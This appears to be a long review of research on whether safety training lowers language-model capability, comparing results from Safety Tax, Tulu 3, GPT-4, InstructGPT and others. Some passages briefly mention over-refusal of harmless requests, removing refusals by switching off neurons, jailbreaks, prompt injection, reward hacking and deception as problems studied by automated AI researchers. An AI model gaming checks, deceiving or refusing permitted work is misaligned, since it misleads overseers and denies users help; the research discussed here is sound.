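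Suppose a model has only two weights, with g_r = (1, 0) and g_s = (−0.5, 1). The inner product is −0.5, so the safety update lowers reasoning performance by 0.5η. If g_s were (0, 1) instead, the update would change only the second weight, which has no immediate effect on reasoning, and reasoning performance would stay the same to a first approximation.

The approximation holds for small steps. Over a long run, a model can lose reasoning ability even if the two gradients hardly conflict at first. If a finished reasoning model is near a peak in its reasoning score, the reasoning gradient is close to zero, and small changes to the weights have almost no effect on the score. The drop from larger changes depends on how sharply the score falls away from the peak. It grows roughly with the square of the distance the weights move, so moving them twice as far lowers the score about four times as much.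 This is one reason the learning rate and the number of passes through the data can matter as much as the content of the safety examples.

The formula gives the capability lost if safety and reasoning gradients conflict, but none of this establishes that they must. Researchers have to measure how often they conflict in real models. Sun and colleagues use the formula to design a training method that removes the conflicting part of the safety update, and they report that the method preserves general reasoning in models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters.

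### The *Safety Tax* experiment

The largest reported losses come from reasoning models. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of training a model to refuse harmful requests after it had completed reasoning training.

Huang and colleagues' main model was s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on examples of long reasoning. This training had made the model much better at mathematics and science but much less safe. Huang and colleagues measured safety by the percentage of 1,000 harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset that drew a harmful answer, according to a separate moderation model. This harmful score was 16.7 for the Qwen model and 60.4 for s1.1-32B.

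They then fine-tuned s1.1-32B on one of two safety datasets, each with 1,000 examples. The examples from SafeChain contain a long chain of thought about why someone might be asking and what harm could follow, and then a refusal. For the other dataset, DirectRefusal, Huang and colleagues put the same short thought, "I should not answer this question!", before each of a set of existing refusals. Both times, they updated all of the model's weights and went through the data five times. The DirectRefusal run took about ten minutes on eight H200 processors.

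They tested reasoning with AIME24 (competition mathematics problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems).

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen model, before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| s1.1-32B, before safety training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| After SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |
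| After DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |

SafeChain lowered average reasoning accuracy by 7 points and roughly halved the harmful score. DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered the average by 31 points, to 8 points below that of the Qwen model, so ten minutes of safety training had removed more than the entire gain from reasoning training. DirectRefusal also lowered accuracy more for each point it took off the harmful score, by about half a point compared with about a quarter of a point for SafeChain.

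AIME24 has only 30 problems but counts as much as MATH500 in the average. Its 10-point fall after SafeChain means three fewer correct answers, which is too few to measure the loss precisely, yet it accounts for almost half of the fall in the average. Counting every question equally reduces the SafeChain loss to about 5 points and increases the DirectRefusal loss to about 37, so the DirectRefusal loss is large under either average.

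It is less certain what the DirectRefusal model lost. Its training data contained no examples of long reasoning and 1,000 examples in which the reasoning ended after one sentence. The model may have learned to reason less before answering any question, including mathematical ones, or it may have refused some harmless problems. Huang and colleagues report its accuracy without separating refusals from wrong answers. A user would get poor results either way, but a model that has only stopped reasoning at length might be easier to repair than one that has lost some of its mathematical knowledge.

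In one of their examples, safety training made an answer less accurate without making it safer. They asked for "the f word in Spanish", which they class as a harmful question. Before safety training, s1.1-32B thought at length and found the word. After training on SafeChain, it thought more briefly and did not refuse, but said that Spanish has no direct equivalent and listed several other vulgar words. A single example cannot show how often this happens.

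Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other reasoning models built on the same Qwen model, testing them only on GPQA. DeepSeek32B was trained on text generated by DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, and LIMO32B was trained on a small set of worked solutions.

| Model | GPQA before | After SafeChain | After DirectRefusal | Harmful score before | After SafeChain | After DirectRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
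| s1.1-32B | 58.59 | 51.52 | 35.35 | 60.4 | 30.8 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek32B | 55.56 | 54.55 | 40.40 | 50.7 | 42.1 | 6.3 |
| LIMO32B | 49.49 | 41.41 | 34.85 | 29.5 | 30.5 | 1.2 |

DirectRefusal lowered the scores of the two additional models by about 15 points each. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek32B's score by only one point, or two questions on a test of 198. Huang and colleagues suspect the drop was small because the SafeChain text came from a model in the R1 family and so resembled what DeepSeek32B already wrote. DeepSeek32B's harmful score also fell by less than s1.1-32B's, which they take as evidence that the trade-off still holds.

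The LIMO32B result is difficult to reconcile with a simple trade-off. Fine-tuning on SafeChain lowered the model's GPQA score by 8 points and left it slightly more harmful than before, so a gain in safety cannot explain the loss in reasoning. Fine-tuning on any unfamiliar text might have caused the same loss. The SafeChain paper reported that its data could raise some reasoning scores, so the dataset's effect appears to depend heavily on the details of training and testing.

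### Later tests of the same effect

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found even larger losses in a smaller model, s1.1-7B. The researchers again updated all the weights and trained for five passes. The work is a partial replication, since it shares a researcher and nearly the same training recipe with *Safety Tax*, but it adds two safety datasets, STAR-1 and R1-ACT. STAR-1 contains reasoning about whether a request complies with a written safety policy. R1-ACT uses a fixed sequence in which the model restates the problem, assesses whether it is harmful and then decides how to respond.

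| Version of s1.1-7B | GPQA | MATH500 | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | Average | Harmful score on BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 39.9 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 28.7 | 57.8 | 55.1 |
| After STAR-1 | 31.3 | 54.3 | 66.3 | 11.0 | 40.7 | 17.1 |
| After R1-ACT | 24.7 | 20.0 | 35.2 | 4.3 | 21.1 | 40.0 |
| After DirectRefusal | 25.8 | 10.2 | 26.6 | 11.5 | 18.5 | 1.2 |

The average fell by 17 points in the mildest case and by 39 in the worst. Larger losses did not reliably bring more safety. R1-ACT lowered reasoning accuracy by more than twice as much as STAR-1 but left a much higher harmful score on BeaverTails. On three other safety tests, both versions gave safe replies 98.4% of the time, so the measured safety gain also depends on the benchmark.

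Some of these reasoning scores are too low to reflect lost knowledge alone. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so a model that guessed every time would get about 10%. The R1-ACT version got 4.3%. It must often have failed to give an answer the grader accepted, perhaps because it refused or because it exceeded the 5,000-token limit for thinking and answering. The same problem seems to have existed before any safety training, since s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro while an ordinary Qwen chat model of the same size scored 57.4%. The averages therefore reflect both worse reasoning and missing or unaccepted answers, in unknown proportions.

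Xie and colleagues also found that training on more safety examples moved the model's behaviour further from that of the starting model and lowered its reasoning scores further, as expected under the forgetting account. They attribute the damage mainly to safety examples that other models wrote, and found that rewriting the examples in the target model's own words prevented much of it.

*Beyond SFT* (2025) reports a similar but less uniform pattern. Its experiments used the STAR-1, SafeChain and R2D-R1 datasets and tested the resulting models on GPQA, MATH500 and two years of AIME problems. Supervised safety training could weaken reasoning, but the effect depended on the quality and consistency of the data. This conclusion is more cautious than that of Huang and colleagues, who considered the trade-off in their own pipeline "unavoidable".

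All of these were small fine-tuning experiments, as was the 2026 work by Kim and colleagues. Sun and colleagues used much larger models, with up to 671 billion parameters, but they were testing a method meant to prevent the loss of capability. Their results on the largest models therefore do not replicate the losses in *Safety Tax*.

### Safety training as the last step

The main weakness of this case is that most of the recent evidence comes from one experimental design. Researchers take an open model that someone else has finished training, train it further on safety data alone, and test it without any additional reasoning training to recover lost accuracy. A commercial developer can mix safety examples with mathematics and code, check the scores during training, and discard a run that halves the model's accuracy.

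Huang and colleagues put safety training after reasoning training, following the order in DeepSeek's report on R1. In that report, DeepSeek describes a later stage that trains the model to be helpful and harmless while also refining its reasoning. Huang and colleagues left out the further reasoning training and used supervised fine-tuning where DeepSeek used reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that their results might not apply to safety alignment by reinforcement learning.

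People who think safety training lowers capability can reasonably reply that the order of training is realistic. At least one leading developer has done safety training after reasoning training, and anyone who adds refusal training to a downloaded model does much the same as the researchers did. The need to mix in other material is also consistent with their view, because that material would be unnecessary if safety training left existing skills intact.

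Mixing in pretraining data also does not always prevent losses. InstructGPT went through a full commercial pipeline, with eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement-learning episode, and still lost some accuracy on DROP and translation. Lin and colleagues tried adding up to four times as much pretraining text as alignment data. This protected reading comprehension well but did less for common sense and translation than averaging the weights did. They suggest that even this much text is only a tiny part of the original pretraining data, so the model gets almost no practice at some abilities. A developer that prevents the losses its tests reveal can still miss losses in abilities it did not test.

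This reply gives good reason to expect some loss whenever a developer trains a model on narrow safety data, but it does not show that a commercial model would lose 31 points. That loss came from training on 1,000 nearly identical thoughts, repeated five times, with no reasoning practice in between. InstructGPT's remaining losses of 2 or 3 points on few-shot DROP and translation come from a more realistic process, but its developers had hardly trained it to refuse. To estimate the loss for a current commercial model, a developer would have to train two copies through the same full pipeline, one with the safety data and one without, and publish both sets of scores.

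## The case that the cost is close to zero or negative

Researchers who think alignment barely reduces capability usually argue that a capable model can already decline requests, because its pretraining text contains many examples of people doing so. Safety training mainly has to change when the model declines, and such a small adjustment need not affect its arithmetic or translation. They add that a base model often fails to use abilities it has, because it has learned to continue text rather than answer questions. Training on human preferences teaches it to answer, so its scores may even rise.

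On this view, the 31-point loss that Huang and colleagues measured reflects their crude procedure, and careful developers should lose far less.

### What a model can do before safety training

Ma and colleagues found some direct support for the idea that refusing is an existing skill. Their system prompt makes a model write COMPLY or REFUSE before each reply. They gave this prompt to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B before doing any safety training of their own, and overwrote the decision with REFUSE on 104 harmful requests. Every reply was safe, so the models could already refuse properly but had been making the wrong decision.

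However, training changed more than the decision, since most of the replies were still safe when the researchers forced the trained models to write COMPLY. Both starting models had also received some safety training from their developers, so the experiment doesn't show what a base model can do.

In *AlphaAlign*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a base model, Qwen2.5-3B, with reinforcement learning. They rewarded it for refusing harmful requests and penalised it for refusing harmless ones, but gave it no examples of safety reasoning to imitate. The model learned to recognise a harmful request hidden inside a fictional scenario, and it refused fewer harmless requests as training went on. This suggests that pretraining had already taught it much of the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

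A different kind of experiment supports the claim about unused knowledge. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) took factual questions that Qwen3-8B-Instruct had failed three times in a row. They used an index of a large text collection to separate facts that appeared often from facts that never appeared, which the model had probably never seen. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on the absent facts and tested it on the common ones, using different kinds of relation in the two sets.

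The model answered none of the test questions before training and 10.1% afterwards, compared with 0.96% after supervised fine-tuning on the same data. The training contained none of the tested facts, so the model must have already known at least some of them and become better at recalling them. Most of the gain came from having the model repeatedly generate new answers and learn from the correct ones.

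Training in this experiment rewarded correct facts, so the result shows that further training can make stored knowledge easier to retrieve, but it doesn't show that training on human preferences or refusals has this effect.

### Early comparisons of base and aligned models

The best-known early evidence comes from Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models of several sizes on two sets of human preferences. Contractors chose the better of two replies for the helpfulness set. For the harmlessness set, they tried to provoke the model into helping with something like a bank robbery and marked the more harmful reply. The harmlessness data makes this experiment closer to safety alignment than InstructGPT was.

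Bai and colleagues averaged accuracy over seven tests: MMLU, Lambada, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, two versions of ARC, and TriviaQA. Small models scored lower after alignment training, a drop the researchers called a severe alignment tax. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher than their base versions with zero-shot prompts and about the same with few-shot prompts. The researchers' answer to whether alignment training compromises capability in large models was "an almost-categorical no". They warned that studying only small models could give a misleading picture of large ones.

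The Anthropic researchers attributed the gains in their larger models to larger models being less prone to catastrophic forgetting. InstructGPT doesn't fully fit this explanation, since the version with 175 billion parameters lost more on reading and translation than the one with 6 billion. The choice of tests may account for part of the disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues found InstructGPT's biggest losses on tests with written answers, whereas most of the Anthropic tests are multiple-choice. The larger Anthropic models improved on every test except TriviaQA, which requires written answers.

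Bai and colleagues also applied the same training to models already specialised for Python, and the models' HumanEval scores improved. The researchers thought this was probably because the models had become better at following instructions in general. If so, the helpfulness data may have produced the gain, and the harmlessness data could still have lowered the scores slightly.

OpenAI made a similar comparison for GPT-4, a much stronger model. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives its scores before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a large set of exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model averaged 74.0%, and OpenAI concluded that the training had not substantially changed the model's capability. Scores on individual exams changed much more.

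| Exam | Base model | After RLHF | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 67.0 | 72.0 | +5.0 |
| SAT reading | 92.3 | 90.4 | −1.9 |
| SAT writing | 90.9 | 84.1 | −6.8 |
| SAT mathematics | 91.4 | 86.2 | −5.2 |
| GRE quantitative | 57.5 | 67.5 | +10.0 |
| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 51.7 | 63.3 | +11.6 |
| Medical knowledge self-assessment | 77.9 | 74.7 | −3.2 |
| Advanced sommelier theory | 74.8 | 77.1 | +2.3 |

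Much of this movement could be chance. The GRE percentages are consistent with a 40-question section, where the 10-point rise would be four more correct answers. There is no obvious reason for preference training to raise GRE mathematics scores but lower SAT mathematics scores.

OpenAI left out the free-response questions because its method of collecting written answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions. That was fair, but it means the result covers only one kind of test. The result also measures the effect of RLHF as a whole, of which refusal training is one part.

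### Removing the safety data from Tülu 3

A better way to isolate the effect of safety data is to train the same model with and without it. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly documented models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes such an experiment. The developers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture of conversation, mathematics, code, instruction-following and safety data, then repeated the training several times, leaving out one part of the mixture each time.

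The report's published average includes the safety score as one of twelve results, so it doesn't measure capability alone. Removing the safety data from training lowered the average from 60.1 to 58.0, but about three quarters of that drop came from the safety score itself. The table gives the plain mean of the other eleven scores, calculated from the published results.

| Training mixture | Mean of the 11 other scores | Safety score |
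|---|---|---|
| Everything | 57.1 | 93.1 |
| Without safety data | 56.5 | 74.7 |
| Without WildChat (real conversations with chatbots) | 55.6 | 95.2 |
| Without synthetic data for specific skills | 55.3 | 93.9 |
| Without mathematics data | 55.0 | 93.5 |

Including the safety data raised the safety score by 18 points and the mean of the other scores by about half a point. The developers called safety "orthogonal" to the other skills, meaning that the safety data hardly affected them. The largest drops were in mathematics, where the model with safety data scored 1.1 points lower on the MATH test and 0.7 lower on GSM8K. It scored nearly 2 points higher on DROP, HumanEval and IFEval.

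The half-point gain is too small to rely on. The developers trained the full mixture with five random seeds, which change things like the order of the examples, and the published averages ranged from 59.8 to 60.1. They kept the best run as the final model, so a little of its lead over the version without safety data may be luck. For the 70-billion-parameter model, averages across three seeds ranged from 70.0 to 72.6, which is wide enough to hide a substantial loss of capability from safety training or to make one appear where there is none.

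Even so, this is probably the clearest evidence for a cost near zero. Both versions went through the same process, and the safety data was fairly ordinary refusal training. It also included harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which the developers found useful for preventing over-refusal. But the experiment covers only supervised fine-tuning of the smaller model, not the effect of safety data in the later preference training that *Tulu 3* describes.

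### Adding safety training to a finished chat model

More recent experiments often start from a model that its developer has already aligned. Ma and colleagues compared their own method with several others on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same training conversations for each. Half were multi-turn attacks and half were harmless. The SFT version trained the model on its own refusals and helpful replies, while the DPO version used pairs of safe and unsafe replies.

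| Test | Original | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.34 | 67.36 | 68.28 |
| HellaSwag | 80.49 | 79.09 | 80.35 |
| Winogrande | 78.69 | 75.37 | 78.37 |
| GSM8K | 69.60 | 69.60 | 70.13 |
| TruthfulQA | 54.55 | 53.95 | 54.71 |
| IFEval | 46.40 | 44.55 | 46.77 |
| Six-test average | 66.34 | 64.99 | 66.44 |
| Safe replies to attacks | 59.9 | 75.9 | 69.4 |

DPO left the average unchanged, and SFT lowered it by 1.35 points. Each average has a 95% confidence interval of about one point either way, and Ma and colleagues concluded that none of the methods meaningfully changed capability. That may be slightly generous to SFT, since five of the six scores fell and the other stayed the same. On Qwen3-8B, however, SFT raised the average by 0.9 points and DPO lowered it by 0.8. Since SFT lowered the average on one model and raised it on the other, it probably has no large effect on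 either.

The safest version of Llama gave safe replies to 92.9% of attacks, 33 points more than the original. Its average score on six tests was 65.8, about half a point below the original's. If safety and capability traded off at a fixed rate, a safety gain of that size should have lowered the average much more.

Kim and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and measured a loss of 5.4 points. The two experiments used different preference data and mostly different tests, and Ma and colleagues ran theirs without the chat template. They think safety training has little effect on scores obtained this way, and likelihood scoring can miss refusals. SFT also lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 6.20 to 5.67 and raised the share of harmless requests it refused on one test from 30% to 46%. DPO barely changed the MT-Bench score and raised the refusal rate to 34%.

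The cost also depends on the strength of the training. Qwen3-8B hardly changed with DPO's published settings, so the researchers raised the learning rate and trained for eight passes. Safe replies then rose from 46% to 80%, and the average score fell by 0.8 points. Developers who report no loss of capability should therefore also show that the training made the model considerably safer.

### Ten kinds of misbehaviour and a loose capability check

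Developers want more than safety alignment in the narrow sense. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* covers a wider range of ten problems, including flattery, deception, social bias, leaking private information and hiding uncertainty. Most of these concern value alignment, but one is compliance with jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's training.

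The researchers were AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For each of ten problems, the agents proposed training methods, applied them to an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and tried to improve its scores on several safety benchmarks. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in total, and the best ones also reduced the targeted problem on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

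To stop the agents from improving safety by making models less capable, Chen and colleagues tested every trained model on 300 questions from MMLU, 200 from GSM8K and 200 from IFEval. They rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of the three tests lay entirely below the original model's.

This rule is lenient. On 200 questions, a model that scores 75% has an interval of about 6 points either way, so its score must fall by roughly 12 points before the two intervals separate. Chen and colleagues put the threshold at 11 to 13 points and say that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged.

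The winning methods kept MMLU scores level or raised them for eight of the ten problems, and did the same for GSM8K scores for seven. The method against reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success, lowered the GSM8K score by 10 points. IFEval scores fell for all ten problems, including drops of 9.5 to 12 points for jailbreaks, deception, privacy, hallucination and prompt injection (following instructions that someone has hidden in a document).

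Each of these falls passed the check, but together they are hard to dismiss as noise. If rises and falls were equally likely and the ten results were independent, the chance of all ten falling would be about one in a thousand. The results are not fully independent, because the tests used the same questions throughout and some problems shared a starting model. A real decline is also plausible, because a model that learns to resist user pressure or instructions in a document might become less responsive to harmless instructions about format. The agents seem to have anticipated this, since one of their methods against deception included examples of obeying such instructions.

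Chen and colleagues also ran week-long searches on two larger open models, scoring ten safety measures together. On Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the agents submitted 227 trained models, and 137 passed every check. The best of these scored 38.7 on a combined measure of safety improvement, so large safety gains were possible without a detectable loss in arithmetic. Twelve rejected models scored higher, but all of them refused too many harmless requests, and the top four, which scored between 43 and 54, also failed the GSM8K arithmetic check.

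Keeping the capability loss small also took some effort. In 63% of the 1,601 methods, the agents added something to protect existing skills, such as ordinary instruction data or a penalty for moving away from the original model. People who think alignment reduces capability could cite this as evidence that skills need protecting. Those who think the loss is close to zero can reply that the protection takes few resources and any competent developer would use it.

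In the study's most realistic test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align a production model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some supervised training on alignment but little of Anthropic's later alignment training. Sonnet could write training data but not invent new training methods. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best dataset, with around 2,400 examples, brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The scores come from Petri, a tool that uses one model to hold test conversations with another and judge its behaviour.

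So few examples could plausibly leave most of a model's abilities unchanged, which fits the idea that alignment is a small adjustment. But the figures of 65% and 72% measure alignment, not capability. Chen and colleagues caution that they checked capability only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction following, and that their methods may have harmed abilities they did not measure. They also did not test whether the improvements would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

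### Written principles and filtered pretraining text

Training a model to reason from written principles, rather than just to refuse, does not protect its existing skills if the training includes nothing else. Even STAR-1, the policy-based dataset that did the least damage in tests by Xie and colleagues, lowered a small reasoning model's score by 17 points.

Developers can also remove dangerous material before pretraining. A model that never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous has less to refuse, and developers don't have to alter its weights later to suppress that knowledge. The early filtering by Ngo and colleagues slightly worsened general language modelling. But in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material related to biological threats from the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models and observed no loss of unrelated capabilities.

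The word "unrelated" is important because filtering is meant to remove some capability. Even the intended loss may not show up in a general benchmark score. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, 166 of them on virology. If filtering reduced a model's accuracy on those from 50% to the 25% expected from guessing, its pooled MMLU score would fall by 0.3 points.

### From a steady average to no loss

Gains on other tests can also offset unintended losses in an aggregate score. For example, after their experiment on the base model, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues applied a fuller version of their method to three chat models. This version also rewarded a reply to a harmless request if a separate model judged the reply more helpful than average. The last two columns are calculated from their results.

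| Starting model | MMLU | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | Mean change | Mean change without AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | −0.1 | +4.4 | +6.7 | +3.7 | +2.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | −2.1 | −8.3 | +10.0 | −0.1 | −5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −1.6 | +2.9 | +7.9 | +3.1 | +0.7 |

The researchers describe their method as maintaining or improving capability. That is a reasonable summary for the Qwen models, apart from a small fall on MMLU. For Llama, arithmetic fell by more than 8 points, but a gain in a conversational evaluation offset this, so the three-test mean barely moved. Anyone who saw only the mean would conclude that the training had not reduced capability.

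Defenders of the low-cost view can answer part of this objection well by pointing to the individual scores. In the Tülu 3 experiment, none of the eleven scores was more than about a point lower with the safety data, and in the DPO experiment on Llama, none of the six fell by more than a third of a point. Widespread forgetting would have to leave all of these scores nearly unchanged. If the two measurements are treated as independent, the confidence intervals also make a loss of more than about 1.3 points in the six-test DPO average unlikely.

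This answer works less well for abilities that none of the tests measure, such as translation, where InstructGPT had one of its largest losses. It hardly works at all for the automated researchers' methods, which could pass with a 10-point loss. If IFEval fell by 12 points and the other two tests stayed level, the average would fall by only 4 points.

A second reply is that developers should care about the net effect. Nobody releases a model trained on refusals alone, so if helpfulness training adds more capability than refusal training removes, users still get a better model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that the helpfulness reward was crucial for preserving general capability. This supports the reply, but the safety part of the training may still have reduced capability, with the helpfulness part making up the loss. People who say that safety lowers capability are usually comparing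 the model with one given only the helpfulness training, which could in principle have the gain without the loss.

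## The case that an average cannot answer the question

People on both sides of this dispute have relied heavily on average scores. A third group objects that an average can stay level while a model loses abilities its users need. Gains and losses can cancel out between tests or within a single test, and the usual tests don't measure some abilities.

An average score can stay level while the model changes in very different ways, so a developer has to look at the separate results to find out what changed. This doesn't imply that the alignment tax is large, since an average can hide gains as easily as losses.

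### One test can outweigh the rest

In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) wanted to make a model's refusals harder to remove. Someone who has a model's weights can often disable its refusals by switching off a small share of its neurons. The researchers located these neurons and switched them off in stages while training the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), so that it had to learn to refuse using other neurons. At the end they switched the original neurons back on. They trained on 1,000 pairs of replies about safety, 850 ordinary instructions and 150 harmless requests that sound dangerous.

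The paper reports how four models' scores on each of five tests changed after this training. The last two columns of the table show averages of those changes, which are not in the paper.

| Model | ARC Challenge | Winogrande | MMLU | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA | Mean of all five | Mean without TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.00 | −1.50 | −1.77 | −2.25 | +9.14 | +0.72 | −1.38 |
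| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.60 | +1.03 | −3.15 | −2.02 | +13.78 | +2.05 | −0.89 |
| Qwen-3-4B | −0.09 | −0.79 | +0.69 | −1.18 | +11.75 | +2.08 | −0.34 |
| Llama-3-8B | −3.67 | +3.00 | −0.37 | +2.32 | +14.26 | +3.11 | +0.32 |

All four models seem to have gained capability when the average includes TruthfulQA, but three of them lost some when it is left out. The losses are small, and Qwen's is close to zero, but the sign of the alignment tax depends on whether the average includes that one test.

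There is a good case for leaving TruthfulQA out of the average. A model trained on both a common myth and its correction can give either answer, so its score depends partly on its knowledge and partly on which answer it tends to give. Alignment training often aims to change that tendency directly. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) left TruthfulQA out of every comparison that involved a base model. They describe it as a test of a model's default behaviour rather than its knowledge, and the solved examples they gave to base models would have biased that behaviour. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also list better truthfulness separately from general capabilities when they summarise their results.

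An average can reasonably credit a model for no longer repeating myths if the question is whether users are better off overall. But that credit counts the success of the alignment as a gain in capability, so the average gives the wrong answer about what the model lost through alignment. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring tests unrelated to the alignment data.

The issue affects many safety papers, because TruthfulQA is also one of the six tests in the old Open LLM Leaderboard average. The four models here gained an average of about 12 points on TruthfulQA. A gain of that size adds 2 points to a six-test average, enough to cancel a loss of 2.4 points on each of the other five tests.

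An average that excludes TruthfulQA can still hide losses. Llama-3-8B shows a small gain on that average because its gains on Winogrande and HellaSwag made up for a 3.67-point loss on ARC Challenge, or about 43 of 1,172 science questions. These results also reflect an unusual training method. When the researchers trained Gemma on the same data without switching any neurons off, its Winogrande score fell by 0.39 points instead of 1.50, so much of that loss seems to come from the method rather than the safety data.

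### A large loss in arithmetic

The Qwen results in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* show a much larger loss on one test. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary conversations. They then used DPO to train one extra layer on general preferences about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The finished model can make its predictions with or without this layer, and a setting called λ blends the two:

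$$\mathrm{softmax}\big[\lambda\, h_{\text{aligned}}+(1-\lambda)\, h_{\text{start}}\big]$$

Here h stands for the model's raw scores for every possible next token, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. At λ = 0 the extra layer has no effect and the user gets the starting model, while at λ = 1 the user gets the DPO-trained model. Setting λ to 2 moves the raw scores twice as far from the starting model's as training did, which is beyond anything the researchers trained. In theory, this approximates the result of halving β, the strength of the KL penalty, during training.

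| λ | MMLU | CMMLU (a Chinese counterpart) | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.4 | 81.8 | 82.2 | 56.4 | 73.0 |
| 1 | 70.4 | 81.3 | 72.7 | 58.4 | 70.7 |
| 2 | 69.3 | 80.5 | 65.5 | 61.1 | 69.1 |

The fall of almost 17 points on GSM8K was therefore measured on an exaggerated version of the model. The model as trained lost 9.5 points, which is still a lot. In both cases the mean fell by less than a quarter as much as the arithmetic score. Between λ = 0 and λ = 2, the other three tests gained 1.25 points in total, so the entire fall in the mean comes from arithmetic. A reader who saw only the mean might wrongly infer a slight, general decline in ability.

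Preference training does not always damage arithmetic in this way. Under the same procedure, Llama 3.1-8B gained 3.6 points on GSM8K at λ = 1. The data concerned human preferences in general, so the experiment is about value alignment and provides little evidence about refusals.

### Averages inside a single test

A single benchmark score can also hide changes, because it is itself an average. MT-Bench follows every opening question with a second one, and people usually report the mean score for the two replies. For Qwen2.5-7B in the same experiment, the score for the first reply rose from 7.43 to 8.21 at λ = 1, while the score for the second fell from 7.01 to 6.70. The mean rose by about a quarter of a point, although the model had become worse at continuing a conversation.

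In one published example, an aligned model solved a puzzle about which executive parks which coloured car in which space. The follow-up question asked for the car colours in order from last to first, but the model listed popular colours for cars in general, starting with black and white. When the researchers reworded the question to mention the passage above, the model gave the right order, so it had not lost the ability to work it out.

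The researchers blame their preference data, which contains only single exchanges. This can't be the full explanation, because the second score rose to 7.80 when they used DPO on the same data to update the whole model instead of one added layer.

### Questions lost and gained

Harmon and colleagues look at individual questions. They argue that pieces of knowledge can't stand in for one another: a model that forgets one American president has lost something, even if it learns the name of another. They therefore count item flips. A question that the model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards is a loss, and a change in the other direction is a gain. (They call these forgetting and backward transfer.) If L is the share of all questions lost and G the share gained, then

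$$\text{accuracy after}-\text{accuracy before}=G-L$$

An accuracy that stays at 70% after safety alignment could mean that nothing changed, or that the model started getting 20% of the questions wrong and a different 20% right.

Multiple-choice tests complicate the count, because some flips are only lucky guesses that later went wrong. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the k options at random. They estimate the share of flips due to guessing from the two accuracies alone:

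$$L_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,\big(1-a_{\text{after}}\big)$$

where a is accuracy. They subtract this from L, and treat any negative result as zero.

In an invented example, a model answers 700 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly both before and after training, but 120 of its right answers become wrong and 120 of its wrong answers become right. Random guesses on four options are wrong three times out of four, so the 300 wrong answers before training imply that the model guessed on 400 questions and got 100 right by luck. It knew the other 600 answers. The formula multiplies the 100 lucky guesses by the error rate after training, 30%, and attributes 30 of the 120 newly wrong answers to luck. The model therefore lost the other 90, or 15% of the answers it knew before training, even though its average score stayed the same.

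The correction probably subtracts too little. If training had left the model's knowledge unchanged, the model would guess again on the same 400 questions. Each of the 100 lucky answers would then have a 75% chance of going wrong, not 30%, and about 75 questions would flip in each direction. On this reasoning, only about 45 of the 120 losses in the example need another explanation. The adjusted figures that Harmon and colleagues report may therefore overstate how much models forget.

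They applied the method to almost 30 pairs of models, each pair being one model before and after a stage of later training. They used 12 public benchmarks and sorted the close to 100 subject areas into nine groups. The models reasoned in writing before choosing an option, except that base models answered MMLU directly. After instruction tuning, which turns a base model into a chat model, losses were low to moderate overall and highest in the groups labelled "culture" and "knowledge", while mathematics showed substantial gains. Reasoning training applied to base models gave a similar pattern, with larger gains in mathematics and logic, moderate losses in knowledge and large losses in culture.

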